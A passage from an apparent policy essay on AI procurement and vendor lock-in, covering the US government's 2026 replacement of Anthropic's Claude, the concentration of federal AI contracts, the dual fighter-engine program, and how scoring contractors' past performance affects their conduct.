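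This is good evidence that programmers with flexible software can choose among many developers, but much weaker evidence that a tax department or an army can. An OpenRouter customer can often switch by changing a model's name in a line of code, and some of the traffic goes through tools that pick a model automatically. A large institution has to retrain staff and get approvals. The figures also don't follow individual customers, so usage could have spread because new customers chose different models while existing customers kept using the same ones. Arena's ratings are less reliable because developers can tune models to please its voters.

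### Replacing Claude in the US government

The best-documented replacement of an AI vendor arose from a dispute over how the buyer could use the product, not from a trial. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department refused to accept limits beyond those set by law. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then barred the company from military work, with six months to phase it out.

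The Departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services stopped using Claude within days, on the following Monday, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Defense One (2026) reported that GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. The switch showed that the department could change vendors almost at once if it accepted an older model, at least for a while.

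Replacing Claude was harder for the military. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorized for classified work. An official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that rivals were "just behind" in specialized government uses. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran. Meanwhile, some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and others delayed the switch, betting that the Pentagon and Anthropic would settle.

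Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10, and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department missed its end-of-August target but confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People close to the military told the BBC that Claude had still been analyzing data the week before (hronika.info, 2026, *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту*).

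The change took about seven months, well under the 12 to 18 months Saunders had suggested. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to describe the result favorably, and neither offered measurements. Saunders called the cost substantial and expected productivity to suffer, but gave no figure for either.

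Few buyers could replace a vendor this way. The order came from the president, and one official said staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". A manager who finds that an assistant's accuracy has slipped from 90% to 87% lacks that authority, and would have to justify seven months of disruption to regain 3 percentage points. The case also provides little evidence about whether the threat of replacement improves a vendor's conduct. Anthropic knew it might lose a contract worth up to $200m and didn't change its terms.

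Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind. The department now uses several models, and his reasoning applies to other buyers too.

A vendor that loses its place may also come back. On August 27, a federal judge struck down the wider ban but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By late November, GSA was again listing Claude for civilian agencies. An agency that had kept its old prompts and test results could compare Claude with its replacement fairly cheaply.

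### Who holds the federal contracts

Palantir kept its place in Maven while the underlying model changed. Contract data suggest that much of the federal AI money goes to companies like Palantir that build systems around other companies' models. Dawson, Denford and Desouza, in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, counted 1,743 federal AI contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion, 98.9% of it from the Defense Department. The dominant firms include Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, while 87% of vendors hold only one or two contracts.

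A long list of vendors with small contracts doesn't mean that any of them could take over a large one. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, by the same team, interprets the small contracts more hopefully, as a sign that the government is still experimenting.

Concentration is weaker evidence of lock-in than it looks, because a company can also keep winning by being better. Agencies had committed only $7.2 billion, or about 8% of the potential value, so they may be free to take much of the remaining work elsewhere. Figures for parts of the market can mislead too. Palantir won 40% of the unclassified money the Pentagon spent through a simplified method for buying commercial technology in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). That share came to just $27m, most of it from a single award.

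These data and the Arena ratings suggest that there are two different markets. Buyers have a growing choice of good models, but the Pentagon's money is concentrated in firms that connect models to its data and procedures, and competition among models puts little pressure on those firms.

### Two suppliers of fighter engines

In one very large case, the US Air Force kept a rival supplier at work after the first award. In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of engines for the F-15 and F-16 fighters. The Air Force was unhappy with the engine's reliability and the company's response to complaints, so it paid General Electric to develop an alternative. It had later F-16s built with an engine bay that could take either engine. In 1984 it began splitting its yearly orders between the two companies, and General Electric won 75% of the first order.

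GAO told Congress in 2007 that, over the first four years, the Air Force had spent about 30% less on buying engines than the program's baseline estimate. Operating and support costs were about 16% lower, and total costs about 21% lower. These savings are measured against a forecast, so competition accounts for less of them if the forecast was too high or if Pratt & Whitney would have cut its costs anyway.

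The dispute arose again when Congress wanted a second engine for the F-35. GAO estimated that competition would have to save only 10–12% to repay the extra investment. The Defense Department doubted that the savings would cover the cost and ended the second engine program in 2011.

The same calculation applies to an AI buyer on a smaller scale. If California had kept a second assistant connected for $60,000 a year, competition would have had to improve the $444,600 contract by about 13.5%, in price or quality, to cover that expense. Keeping a second supplier is easier with AI than with engines in some ways, because nobody has to pay to develop a rival model and a buyer can move a tenth of its calls from one assistant to another in an afternoon. However, the Air Force could compare its suppliers more easily, by measuring thrust and counting breakdowns. It also bought enough engines every year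 that losing part of its business hurt a supplier, and few buyers of AI services buy enough to have that effect.

### Scoring suppliers' past performance

A buyer may be able to improve a vendor's conduct without replacing the vendor. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) studied an Italian utility that hired contractors for work on its electricity network through auctions decided only on price. The utility began inspecting the work and scoring each contractor on 136 safety and quality requirements, then announced that future auctions would count these scores as well as price.

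Average compliance rose from about 25% to more than 80%, with little sign that the company paid more for it. Compliance had been low while the inspections carried no consequences for future contracts, which suggests that the link to future work caused the increase. Contractors also improved across the whole list of requirements, so they don't seem to have neglected some items to do well on others. They may still have neglected things the inspectors didn't score. The study also covers only one company, where other changes at the same time could have contributed.

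The result supports the theory that re-competition works when good conduct improves a vendor's chance of winning again. But the utility had conditions that most AI buyers lack. It awarded many separate jobs, and changing contractors did not require rebuilding any software. An inspector could also check a safety requirement more easily than a tax department can check an answer about fuel tax.

A tax department that renews one contract a year gives its vendor only one chance a year to gain or lose business because of its past work. If many agencies shared scores of their vendors' work, a vendor that did poor work for one agency could lose business with the others, even if the first agency found it too expensive to switch. Agencies would first have to record how well their vendors perform.
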